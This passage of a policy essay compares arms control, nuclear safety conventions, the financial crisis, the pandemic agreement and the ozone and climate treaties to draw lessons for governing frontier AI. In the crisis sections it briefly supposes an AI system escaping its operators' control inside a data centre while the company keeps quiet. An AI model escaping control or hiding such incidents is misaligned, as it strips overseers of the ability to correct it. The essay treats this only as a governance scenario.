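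Kennedy treated ratification as a bipartisan matter. The White House encouraged senators to attend the signing in Moscow and kept Stevenson, by then a member of the administration, away. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, organised some 30 groups to lobby for the treaty. By this time the groups were stressing that it bound the Soviet Union too. Polls found that at least 60 per cent of the public favoured ratification. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than it needed.

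### Public opinion, the crisis and the price of agreement

Public alarm about fallout made governments discuss a test ban, but it does not explain why they agreed when they did. The alarm peaked in 1959, and the treaty came four years later, after talks had broken down and more than 200 further tests had taken place. The missile crisis and the Soviet quarrel with China fit the timing better. However, the first negotiations after the crisis failed over inspections, as the earlier ones had. Even after coming close to nuclear war, leaders would not accept an agreement that required access to Soviet territory on American terms.

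Both sides gave up very little under the limited treaty. They kept their arsenals and could go on developing new weapons through underground testing, which the United States had known to be practical since 1957. But Khrushchev had rejected similar terms for years, so the easy terms alone don't explain the agreement. Most plausibly, the Cuban missile crisis and the split with China made him want an agreement, and leaving out underground tests made one possible. The movement against fallout influenced which tests the powers gave up and made the treaty easier to ratify.

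Graham suggests that a broader ban was achievable. Kennedy learned how strongly Americans supported a mutual ban only after he had settled for a limited one, partly from how crowds reacted to his speeches. Several advisers believed he then regretted not negotiating a comprehensive treaty. Better polling might have helped him win over the ten more senators he needed, but it would not have persuaded Khrushchev to admit inspectors.

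An AI agreement could likewise begin with what states can check from outside, but it would then leave out most of what happens inside data centres, where the danger would come from.

### Underground tests and the comprehensive ban

Testing increased after 1963, almost all of it underground. France and China refused to sign the treaty and continued to test in the atmosphere, China until 1980. Public concern faded once fallout declined, and Boyer describes the years that followed as a time of apathy about nuclear weapons. The treaty created no agency, and each government monitors the others with its own instruments.

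A comprehensive ban took another 33 years. Negotiators in Geneva could not reach the unanimity their rules required, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September 1996 (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026). The treaty will enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) counts 179 parties but reports that nine of the 44 are not among them. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

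Detection is no longer the main obstacle. Burr and Montford report that by 2003 monitors had a high probability of detecting any test above one kiloton, even underground. The treaty's organisation, which is still only preparatory, has completed more than 90 per cent of a planned network of 337 monitoring sites and laboratories. In *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, a November 2026 interview with Chernenko, the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, said that Russia still operates its 32 sites and sends in their data. About 250 experts were then rehearsing an on-site inspection in Namibia, but they cannot carry out a real one until the treaty is in force.

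States have nevertheless carried out fewer than a dozen nuclear tests in three decades, after more than 2,000 in the five decades before. That restraint now looks less secure. In October 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, although it was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests, as Lewis and Stein (2025) note in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*. Russia has not tested since 1990, but in November 2026 a Russian diplomat said it would respond to any test by another power, according to Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares*.

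## What states agreed to after Chernobyl and other disasters

Unlike the missile crisis of 1962, the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 was an actual disaster, and states adopted two treaties within five months. People often cite Chernobyl as evidence that states accept binding rules only after something has gone badly wrong. The treaties cover what governments must do once an accident is under way, but states have never agreed to compulsory technical standards that might prevent one.

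### The two conventions of 1986

The Chernobyl reactor had no steel and concrete shell to contain an accident, and its core was full of graphite, which burned. The explosion threw radioactive material about 1,500 metres into the air, and the wind carried it over much of Europe. The Soviet government announced nothing until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. By then, other countries had lost more than two days in which they could have taken precautions.

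In May the IAEA's Board called for two conventions, one on reporting accidents and one on helping affected countries. Watanabe reports in *Multilateral conventions* that experts from 62 countries drafted both within five weeks. The IAEA's members adopted them on 26 September, and the convention on reporting took effect a month later because only three states had to consent.

The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and endanger people in another state. The government responsible must tell the IAEA and, directly or through the IAEA, the affected countries. It must report the time, place and nature of the accident, and then whatever it knows about the cause, the material released and the weather that will carry it. Each member must keep a contact point open at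 all hours. The duty to notify covers military reactors as well as civilian ones.

The second convention sets the terms on which countries help one another. A state that receives a request must promptly say whether it can help, but it may refuse. The country that asked for help directs the work in its territory, gives foreign teams legal immunity and cannot sue them for damage they cause. Members also tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could offer.

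Neither convention sets safety standards or provides for inspections. The lawyer Berthold Moser, writing in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), regrets that governments may choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. India complained about this when it signed. Governments also don't have to report a near miss that was never likely to release radioactive material. One state can take another to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice over a dispute, but any member can opt out of this procedure, and several did.

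The negotiators could work so fast partly because others had worked on the problem for more than twenty years. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden signed an agreement on emergency assistance with the IAEA in 1963. A worldwide treaty proved unattainable in the 1960s, and in 1967 the IAEA circulated model agreements that groups of countries could adopt. In 1979, a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The United States, Sweden and the Netherlands then proposed a convention, but IAEA members expected it to take a long time to negotiate and decided to begin with voluntary guidelines, which the agency published in 1984 for assistance and in 1985 for reporting accidents.

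A similar idea led to guidelines after an earlier accident and to treaties after Chernobyl. The most obvious difference is that Chernobyl's fallout landed on other countries, whose governments had all suffered from another government's silence. The treaties were also easy to accept because they require very little of a state until it has an accident. A large release is hard to hide from neighbours with radiation detectors, so reporting it gives away few secrets. The reporting convention now has 136 parties, including a few international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

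### Why reactor safety still depends on peer review

States found it harder to agree on how to prevent another accident. Binding international rules had long covered the safety of ships and aircraft, but a power station stays in one country, and most governments regarded its safety as their own business. Chernobyl weakened that argument, but the IAEA at first only updated its voluntary standards. A German minister, Klaus Töpfer, proposed a safety convention only in 1991, at a conference in Vienna.

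*International convention on nuclear safety*, by Jankowitsch and Flakus, describes the negotiations that followed. About a hundred experts met seven times between May 1992 and February 1994. Some governments wanted the text to cover radioactive waste and the rest of the nuclear industry, but the experts limited it to civilian power stations on land. The IAEA's staff had suggested a general treaty with protocols for different activities, but countries with large nuclear programmes preferred a single document with no protocols, and they prevailed.

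The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) commits its members to "fundamental safety principles" rather than "detailed safety standards". Each country must have a safety law, a regulator that licenses and inspects its plants, and emergency plans that are regularly tested. The country must also make all "reasonably practicable" improvements to old reactors. If a plant still falls short, the government should plan to close it, but may consider the country's energy needs and the economic cost when deciding how soon. The convention took effect in 1996, and NTI, an American security organisation, lists 95 countries that have ratified it.

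Members review one another's compliance. Every three years, each government reports on how it has met its obligations, and the others read the report, send questions and discuss it at a closed meeting. If many of them raise the same concern, that strongly suggests the government should change something, but nobody can force it to.

*Nuclear Safety* (1993), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, explains that the drafters chose this deliberately to win wide support, particularly from countries whose Soviet-designed reactors lacked basic safety features. A stricter convention might have kept out the countries with the most dangerous plants. IAEA lawyers argue in the 2006 volume that peer review has worked better than sceptics predicted. Three times as many delegates came to the second review meeting as to the first, and by 2005 every country with a working nuclear power station had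 joined. That year's meeting concluded that all the members present were complying, though this may reflect a lenient test as much as safe reactors.

In 2010 Japan reported that it had "ensured implementation" of the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The following March, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at its Fukushima Daiichi plant. Hibbs (2015) concludes in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* that Japan had apparently not met the convention's requirements on independent regulation and where to build plants.

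After the Fukushima disaster, states failed to agree on binding new safety rules. Russia and Switzerland soon proposed making IAEA standards and reviews compulsory, but China, India and the United States rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty. Switzerland tried again in 2013 with an amendment that would have set safety targets for both new and existing reactors. European governments, which had already required their own plant owners to keep upgrading, overwhelmingly supported it. The United States had required fewer expensive changes, and American experts feared that many older reactors would have to close. In February 2015 the members dropped the amendment in favour of a joint declaration with no legal force. According to World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change*, the declaration calls for regular safety assessments of existing plants.

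Everyone in this dispute accepted that reactors could melt down, and Switzerland had already drafted an amendment. It failed because the new rules would have been costly for the country that generated the most nuclear power. The 1986 conventions had imposed no comparable cost on any country.

### A financial crisis and a pandemic

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) is a paper from Chatham House, a London research institute, that compares disasters in other fields. Its most encouraging case is the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, which began in the American mortgage market, destroyed more than $2 trillion in asset values and caused bank failures in all the major economies.

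Governments responded with two main international reforms. They replaced a small forum of regulators with the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and coordinates national authorities. Bank supervisors also wrote Basel III, rules that require banks to fund more of their lending with shareholders' money, so that losses are less likely to ruin them. Banks that score above a threshold for global importance must hold extra capital and submit to closer supervision. The United States, China and the European Union all follow Basel III.

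Neither reform is a treaty. The Financial Stability Board cannot legally compel its members to act, and Basel III takes effect only when national authorities write it into their own rules. The crisis substantially changed how countries regulate banks, but it did not produce an international agency with binding authority.

Wilkinson and colleagues give several reasons for this success. The crisis hurt all the major economies at once, regulators understood how the losses had spread, and the central banks and finance ministries that had to act already existed. Governments also had less reason to fear losing business by regulating their own banks, since foreign banks would face similar rules. Poorer countries suffered from the crisis too but had little say in the reforms.

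The WannaCry attack of 2017 was a smaller shock and had much less effect internationally. WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain then reorganised its defences against cyberattacks. The attack helped clarify which targets states consider off limits, but it led to few new international arrangements because no international body had the authority or a procedure to respond.

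COVID-19 was far worse than any of these. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths run from 19 million to 36 million. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) amended their existing health regulations in 2024 but did not adopt a Pandemic Agreement until May 2025, more than five years after the WHO declared an emergency. The United States was by then withdrawing from the WHO, and it left in January 2026.

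The agreement is not yet in force because members postponed the hardest part, an annex on how countries will share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, as well as the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. No country can sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains. Members missed their first deadline, in May 2026. In September, one of the original negotiators warned that delay was putting the process at risk, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026).

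A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026, again without an annex. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports "significant progress" and three more rounds planned for early 2027. The new target is May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

After COVID-19, governments had good reason to expect another catastrophe, but they could not agree on who would provide what to whom. A country that reports a new virus wants a guaranteed share of the vaccines, and a country with a large drug industry worries about what its companies would have to give up. Memories of COVID-19 do not resolve that dispute, and they may do less to encourage compromise as the years pass.

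### The case for preparing for an AI crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues nevertheless think that a crisis may offer the best chance of binding rules on AI. They see the present obstacles as political. The United States has little reason to restrain its leading companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China will not let outsiders examine confidential models. In their view, more summits will not change this, but a crisis might if it gave governments more to lose from inaction than from cooperation. Such a crisis could begin with AI failures that freeze financial markets, an autonomous weapon that provokes a deadly response, or a system that escapes its operators' control. The AI incidents of 2026 did far too little damage to test this idea.

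Their paper identifies four factors that determine whether a crisis leads to effective rules, and recommends preparing for each.

| Factor | Why it matters | Preparation for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Framing** | Governments have to see a shared threat rather than one country's mistake | Joint investigations of causes; crisis exercises |
| **Legitimate authority** | Somebody must decide quickly, and others must accept the decision | Formal emergency roles for government AI safety institutes |
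| **Existing channels** | Crises speed up existing procedures but rarely create new ones | Draft treaties, diplomatic hotlines and contacts between experts |
| **Aligned incentives** | Reforms last only if enough governments and companies still want them later | Help for poorer countries; agreed roles for companies |

Draft treaties are the most concrete of these preparations. Governments would agree in advance on the scope, main duties and technical language, and divide the text into modules so that negotiators could choose the ones that fit the crisis. Existing bodies would handle enforcement where possible. The paper cites as a precedent an American-led draft on refrigerant gases that existed for years before governments agreed to limit those gases in 2016.

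The nuclear cases partly support this advice. In 1986 the IAEA already had guidelines to build on, a Board that could meet within weeks and a staff to organise the talks. But the paper also suggests that governments could leave difficult questions about enforcement, cost-sharing and sovereignty until the treaty is closer to approval. The WHO's members did something similar when they adopted the Pandemic Agreement without its annex, and they have been unable to agree on the annex since. A draft that leaves out the most contentious questions would save time on the parts governments could probably have agreed on quickly anyway.

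*Breaking the deadlock* also overstates Chernobyl's effect. It says the disaster forced cooperation on nuclear safety through binding conventions that the Cold War had blocked. But the 1986 conventions dealt with reporting and assistance. The binding convention on safety came only in 1994, after the Cold War had ended. Odette Jankowitsch-Prevor, secretary to the experts who drafted it, attributes it to a wish "to prevent rather than cure".

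She accepts that catastrophes often lead to treaties. Her examples include the wreck of the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon*, which led to agreements on compensation for oil pollution, and terrorist attacks in 1988 and 1989, which led to a convention on plastic explosives. But governments have also acted without waiting for a disaster. In 1979 they built on earlier IAEA recommendations to adopt a convention on protecting nuclear material from theft during international transport. The superpowers agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they feared what the spread of nuclear weapons might lead to.

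### How a crisis could make agreement harder

A disaster often gives governments somebody to blame, as COVID-19 did. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is least likely to produce good rules when its origins are disputed, people distrust the experts, or one country seems to be at fault. An AI accident could easily meet all three conditions. If a Chinese system caused serious damage in the United States, Americans might conclude that China should not have such systems, rather than that neither country should. The financial crisis was unusual in hurting every major power at about the same time.

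Fear of blame also encourages secrecy. The Soviet Union could not conceal Chernobyl for long because its neighbours could measure the fallout. If an AI system escaped control inside a company's data centre, other countries might have nothing to detect, and the company would have commercial and legal reasons to keep quiet. States might therefore find a duty to report AI accidents, modelled on the 1986 convention, easy to agree on but hard to enforce. The duty would be more useful if it also covered near misses, which the convention leaves out.

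A shock can also speed up a race. Hiroshima inspired a campaign for international control, but Stalin began a crash programme to build a bomb the same month. An AI-assisted attack that disabled a country's power grid would frighten other governments, but it would also show them how much they could gain from the same capability. In the race models, a bigger prize can cancel out the effect of greater fear. Whether governments responded with restraint or more spending would depend partly on whether they blamed AI itself or an enemy with more advanced AI.

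Governments that agree quickly tend to address the failure everyone has just seen. The Soviet Union failed to warn its neighbours in 1986, so negotiators wrote rules about warnings. The reactor's design was a major cause of the accident, but neither convention mentioned it, and the Soviet Union was still running 17 or 18 reactors of that type three years later. Institutions can widen their work afterwards, as the IAEA did when it extended its emergency planning to deliberate attacks. There may be less time to correct a narrow agreement on AI, because AI systems change much faster than reactors do.

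The most serious difficulty is that some catastrophes would leave nobody able to learn from them. A crisis can help only if it is bad enough to change minds in Washington and Beijing but mild enough for both governments to survive and keep control of AI. Nuclear power's technical safety standards are still voluntary after major accidents in 1979, 1986 and 2011. Suppose AI also had three serious accidents, each with a 10 per cent chance that people could not recover from it. The chance of getting through all three would be about 73 per cent. The 10 per cent is invented, but waiting for a disaster is dangerous at any plausible figure. Wilkinson and colleagues call their own approach "second-best" and would prefer governments to agree before a crisis.

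## Why ozone got a strong treaty and climate a weak one

In 1987 industrialised countries made a binding agreement to halve their use of chemicals suspected of destroying the ozone layer. They did so before anyone had proved that the chemicals were responsible, and without waiting for a disaster. Scientists have since reached much firmer agreement about climate change, and most people now regard it as a threat, yet no treaty obliges the largest emitters to cut their carbon dioxide emissions by a set amount. Broad acceptance of a danger is therefore not enough to produce binding limits.

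### From a theory to a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) seemed ideal when chemists invented them in the 1930s because they were stable and cheap, and neither burned nor poisoned people. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and, above all, spray cans. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs drift slowly up to the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine sets off a chain reaction that destroys ozone, which absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. A 1971 estimate had suggested that losing 1 per cent of the ozone would cause 7,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year.

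Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, describes how quickly Americans reacted. Consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1977 Congress let the government regulate any substance it could "reasonably" expect to harm the stratosphere and endanger health, without first having to prove harm. Officials banned CFCs in most spray cans the following year. Sunstein thinks people acted because skin cancer is easy to imagine and spray cans are easy to give up.

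The European public was much less interested, and European governments protected their chemical companies. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that the Americans once found an official European Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. His account may be biased against the Europeans, but Sunstein also finds that industry strongly influenced their position.

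In 1983 the United States, which had already banned CFCs in spray cans, asked other countries to do the same. This would have cost the United States almost nothing, but the Europeans refused. The Vienna Convention of 1985 therefore contained no limits on CFCs. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* explains that the convention instead dealt with research, cooperation and monitoring.

In May 1985 British scientists reported that spring ozone levels over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1960s. Data from American and Japanese satellites had not revealed the loss because computers automatically rejected readings so far below what the models predicted. Chlorine over Antarctica had more than tripled, from 0.6 to 2 parts per billion, with no visible effect on ozone levels before they collapsed.

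The "ozone hole" frightened the public, but Benedick remembers that most scientists treated it as an anomaly during the negotiations, because it did not fit their models and could have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements showed no significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live, and no increase in the ultraviolet light reaching the ground. At existing emission levels, the models predicted no global loss for at least twenty years.

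Formal talks began in December 1986. The American government was divided, and some officials wanted only a freeze on emissions. Opponents of strong controls suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, and Congress and the press ridiculed them. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for aggressive action. The president's economic advisers then calculated that the value of preventing deaths from skin cancer far exceeded the cost of controlling CFCs, and Ronald Reagan decided to support a strong treaty.

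More than sixty countries met in Montreal in September 1987. The United States had proposed cutting CFCs by 95 per cent and the Europeans a freeze, and they settled on a 50 per cent cut by 1998. During the talks, scientists were flying a converted spy plane through the Antarctic stratosphere to find out what was destroying the ozone. In March 1988, an international panel reported proof that CFCs were responsible. The treaty took effect on 1 January 1989, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024).

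### How the Montreal Protocol works

The Protocol limits how much of the listed chemicals each country may produce and consume. Inspectors don't have to count refrigerators, because the treaty defines consumption as

consumption = production + imports − exports

Each chemical counts toward a country's limit according to how much ozone it can destroy, so the country can meet that limit by cutting whichever CFCs are easiest to replace.

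Poorer countries had contributed little to the problem. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced more than 90 per cent of its CFCs, and an Indian diplomat told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." But if poorer countries stayed outside the treaty, CFC production could move to them. The Protocol let them increase their CFC use up to a set level for ten years before they had to cut it. The 1987 text promised them technical assistance, and a revision in 1990 added a fund to pay for their switch to other chemicals. Sunstein puts the fund's initial size at $400 million.

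Article 4 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol* also restricts trade with countries that do not join. Once the main producers are members, a non-member without CFC factories can no longer buy from them. A company that moves its factory to a non-member to escape the limits loses its customers in member countries. Staying outside therefore becomes less attractive as more countries join. The restrictions also reassure members that outsiders won't take over their markets.

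Finally, members can tighten the limits as they learn more. Expert panels regularly review the science, the environmental effects, the technology and the costs. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) calls this flexibility perhaps the Protocol's greatest strength. After the 1988 proof, governments met in London in 1990 and agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000. The treaty originally covered eight chemicals and now covers more than 90. By the time Sunstein wrote, global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95 per cent.

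### DuPont's change of position

DuPont, an American company, was the world's largest producer of CFCs. One of its senior executives told a Senate panel in the 1970s that the ozone theory was "purely speculative". DuPont later said it had expected any depletion to be gradual, which would leave time for research before governments imposed further rules.

DuPont changed its position in two steps. In September 1986 a coalition of about 500 firms that made or used CFCs accepted the idea of international controls, and DuPont supported a freeze on emissions. But on 4 March 1988, almost six months after the Montreal meeting, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, still wrote to senators that the evidence did not show a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". Greenpeace's critical study *Du Pont* quotes the letter. Later that month, a week after the scientific panel reported, Heckert announced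 that DuPont would stop making CFCs entirely. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* noted that he gave no date.

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997) argues that DuPont supported the ozone treaty largely out of economic interest. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and DuPont had promising alternatives that would sell for more if governments restricted the old chemicals. It also faced possible regulation at home, and a treaty would impose the same limits on its foreign rivals and create a worldwide market for the replacements.

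This explains the first step well but is less convincing for the second, because DuPont's commercial prospects can hardly have changed much in three weeks, while the scientific evidence had. The new findings probably did influence DuPont, but the company already expected to survive a ban. Imperial Chemical Industries, the British producer that had helped turn its government against controls, later saw similar opportunities and changed its position too.

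### The IPCC and the Kyoto Protocol

The IPCC, the climate panel that people often suggest as a model for AI, grew partly out of the ozone talks. Before the IPCC, a small and largely self-selected group of scientists assessed climate research for the United Nations. In the summer of 1987 Benedick recommended a larger body under government authority, because he thought its findings would be more credible. Some officials who disliked environmental rules supported him because they hoped governments would gain more control over the science, which environmental groups feared. Governments created the IPCC in 1988.

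Scientists on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assess published research rather than doing their own, other experts review their drafts, and governments approve the summaries line by line. A government that has approved the wording finds it harder to dismiss the conclusions later. Benedick believes the panel has largely earned the respect he hoped it would. But governments that accepted the panel's account of what was happening to the climate could still disagree about who should pay to prevent it.

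More than 180 countries signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992. It aims to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but sets no limits on emissions, mainly because the United States resisted them. In 1995 its members agreed to negotiate limits for industrialised countries only.

In 1997, before the Kyoto talks had finished, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution asking President Clinton not to sign any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would limit American emissions without setting limits for developing countries over the same period. The Montreal Protocol would have failed the second test, since it gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but the Senate had approved it unanimously. Senators were evidently willing to let poorer countries act later when the cost to Americans was small.

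The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 required industrialised countries as a group to reduce emissions to about 5 per cent below their 1990 level by 2008–2012. The United States was to cut by 7 per cent, Japan by 6 and the European Union by 8. Developing countries had no limits. Some countries' targets were easier to meet than they looked. Russia promised to stay at its 1990 level when economic collapse had already reduced its emissions to 70 per cent of that. Germany's emissions were already 10 per cent below their 1990 level, largely because industry had shrunk in the former East Germany.

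Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The protocol took effect in 2005 without the United States. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, it had no trade restrictions against countries that stayed out or missed their targets. Canada had promised a 6 per cent cut, but by 2003 its emissions had risen by 24 per cent, and it later withdrew.

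### Paris and the American withdrawal

The Paris Agreement of 2015 avoided the argument over national limits by letting each country choose its own target. Members must submit targets and report on their progress, but they have no legal duty to meet them. Almost every country joined. In Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* (2021), the economist Scott Barrett discussed a game that tested this kind of agreement and concluded that such agreements give countries no assurance that others will do their share.

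The United States has now left the Paris Agreement. Dawn reported that the UN had received its notice of withdrawal, dated 27 January 2025, and the exit took effect a year later. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would also leave the 1992 climate convention and the IPCC. Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* notes that no other country has ever announced that it wants to leave the convention. The withdrawal from the convention takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026).

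### What people believe and what they would pay

Most Americans still consider climate change a threat. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Alone together* (2026) reports on more than 143,000 interviews in 140 countries and territories during 2025. Worldwide, 75 per cent of adults thought climate change was a very or somewhat serious threat to people in their country over the next 20 years, the highest share since the poll began in 2019.

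| | Very serious threat | Somewhat serious threat | Think most others see a very serious threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 51% | 20% | 10% |
| **European Union** | 52% | 33% | 24% |
| **China** | 23% | 61% | 29% |
| **India** | 33% | 33% | 31% |

The share of people in rich countries who see climate change as a very serious threat fell to 49 per cent, below half for the first time. It has dropped by at least 10 points since 2023 in Britain, Canada and Spain.

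Lloyd's Register Foundation emphasises the gap between what people think and what they believe others think, which is 41 points in the United States. That figure probably exaggerates the misunderstanding, because the poll asked how "most people" see the threat. When 51 per cent of a country calls it very serious, someone who guesses that most people consider it somewhat serious is nearly right. The misjudgement is clearer in Portugal, where 66 per cent see a very serious threat but only 24 per cent think most others do.

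People who work on environmental policy make similar mistakes. *United Nations Environment Assembly attendees underestimate public willingness to contribute* reports that 191 people at the 2024 assembly guessed, on average, that 37 per cent of the world's population would give 1 per cent of their income to climate action. In surveys, 69 per cent say they would.

People's stated willingness to pay for climate action is a poor guide to whether they will pay. *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes experiments by Tiede and colleagues with more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. In one, 37 per cent said they were willing to donate 1 per cent of their household income to the environmental charity WWF, but only 4 per cent did so when they had the chance. Participants had guessed that 23 per cent would donate, which was somewhat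 below the share who said they were willing but far above the share who did.

Tiede and colleagues also told some participants that 68 per cent of people were willing to donate. This made them more likely to say they would donate, but had no obvious effect on how many did. The University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change does little* describes another German study, in which learning about wide support for climate action did not meaningfully change people's own beliefs or intentions. These results weaken the foundation's suggestion that publicising the true level of concern could speed up climate action.

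Someone who refuses to donate may still support a treaty. They may see little point in paying alone but vote for a tax that everyone has to pay, as a player in an assurance game would. But a government cannot tell from a poll showing 69 per cent support how much of that support would remain if fuel prices rose.

### Why the outcomes differed

Ozone got the stronger treaty despite weaker scientific evidence, as governments acted while the cause of the ozone hole was still in doubt. The speed of the harm does not explain much of the difference, because CFCs and carbon dioxide both stay in the atmosphere for a very long time and both threatened people mainly in the future. Ozone did have the advantage of a vivid image, a hole in the planet's shield, and of a disease that people already feared.

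Money explains more of the difference between the two treaties. Sunstein compares what American analysts expected each treaty to do for the United States alone, using figures from the Environmental Protection Agency for ozone and from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer for climate.

| Billions of dollars | Benefits to US | Costs to US | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Montreal, all members comply** | 3,575 | 21 | +3,554 |
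| **Montreal limits, US acts alone** | 1,373 | 21 | +1,352 |
| **Kyoto, all members comply** | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| **Kyoto limits, US acts alone** | 0 | 325 | −325 |

The estimated benefits of the Montreal Protocol were about 170 times its costs, while the estimated costs of the Kyoto Protocol were about 27 times its benefits. The ozone figures are in 1985 dollars and the climate figures in 1990 dollars, but the difference is too small to matter here.

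These estimates depend on the aims and assumptions behind them. The agency wanted a treaty, and most of the benefits it counted came from preventing skin cancer deaths as late as 2165, which count for little unless one gives heavy weight to future generations. Other economists have estimated much greater damage from climate change than Nordhaus and Boyer did. American negotiators had also asked for strong ozone controls before the president's advisers finished their study, so the calculations alone did not create American policy. But senators of both parties had the rough impression that Montreal was cheap and Kyoto was expensive.

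Kyoto's benefits were small largely because the treaty would have done little to slow warming. Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to reduce warming by 0.03°C by 2100, since it left out the countries whose emissions were growing fastest. A senator could therefore believe climate change was extremely dangerous and still vote against Kyoto.

The most important difference is probably that the United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if nobody else did. In the race models, this corresponds to a player that holds back whatever its rivals choose. That may also explain why states cooperated on ozone without knowing where the danger point was, although such uncertainty had ruined cooperation in the threshold experiments. The United States still needed a treaty to solve the problem. The Environmental Protection Agency predicted that half the ozone layer would disappear by 2100 without controls,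 49 per cent if only the United States acted, and 1.2 per cent under the Montreal Protocol.

Rich countries also expected to suffer from ozone loss, so paying poorer countries to join was in their own interest. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) notes that the likely victims of climate change are relatively poor and cannot pay the rich emitters to stop. Magraw recalls in *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”* that parts of the US government were displeased when he helped organise a conference in 1990 on who would win and lose from a warmer climate.

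Substitutes made CFC limits cheap, but many of them did not exist when governments signed the treaty. Benedick says that its targets were beyond the best technology then available, and that companies raced to find alternatives because they knew the CFC market would shrink. One replacement for the CFCs used to clean circuit boards came from citrus fruit. The treaty therefore lowered the cost of meeting its own limits. In 1987, governments needed enough progress to make a substitute believable, and a few large producers who could expect to sell it. Fossil fuels had no such replacement in 1997. They powered whole economies, and American companies fought the Kyoto limits hard.

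Barrett puts more weight on how a treaty is designed. *Environment and Statecraft* argues that governments usually care only about their own interests, so a treaty has to give them incentives to cooperate. Montreal's trade restrictions and fund provided such incentives, and Kyoto had nothing comparable. But negotiators could not simply have copied the trade restrictions. Members of the Montreal Protocol could refuse to buy CFCs from outsiders with little harm to their own economies. Almost everything a country exports takes energy to make, so a similar ban for carbon would disrupt most of world trade, and few governments would believe a threat to impose it. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett 2008) accepts that strong trade restrictions might lack credibility and recommends separate agreements for individual gases. Governments did roughly this in 2016, when they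 added limits on one family of refrigerant gases to the Montreal Protocol.

Two cases are too few to establish which of these advantages was essential, especially as they reinforced one another. But the cases show that broad acceptance of a risk can last for decades without producing binding limits, and that governments sometimes accept such limits on much weaker evidence. Belief still mattered for ozone, because without the 1974 theory nobody would have looked for substitutes. The proof of 1988 then helped turn a 50 per cent cut into a complete phase-out within about two years, as most of the governments and companies concerned could by then afford to act on it.

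Frontier AI resembles the ozone problem in some ways and the climate problem in others. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and they depend on specialised chips from a small number of suppliers, so members of an agreement could deny those chips to outsiders. But AI is useful across the whole economy, as fossil fuels are, and no leading company has a safer product ready that would sell better if its current one were banned. A country that restricted AI alone would also protect itself less than one that restricted CFCs alone, since its rivals could still build dangerous AI.

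## Why chemical weapons have an inspectorate and biological weapons do not

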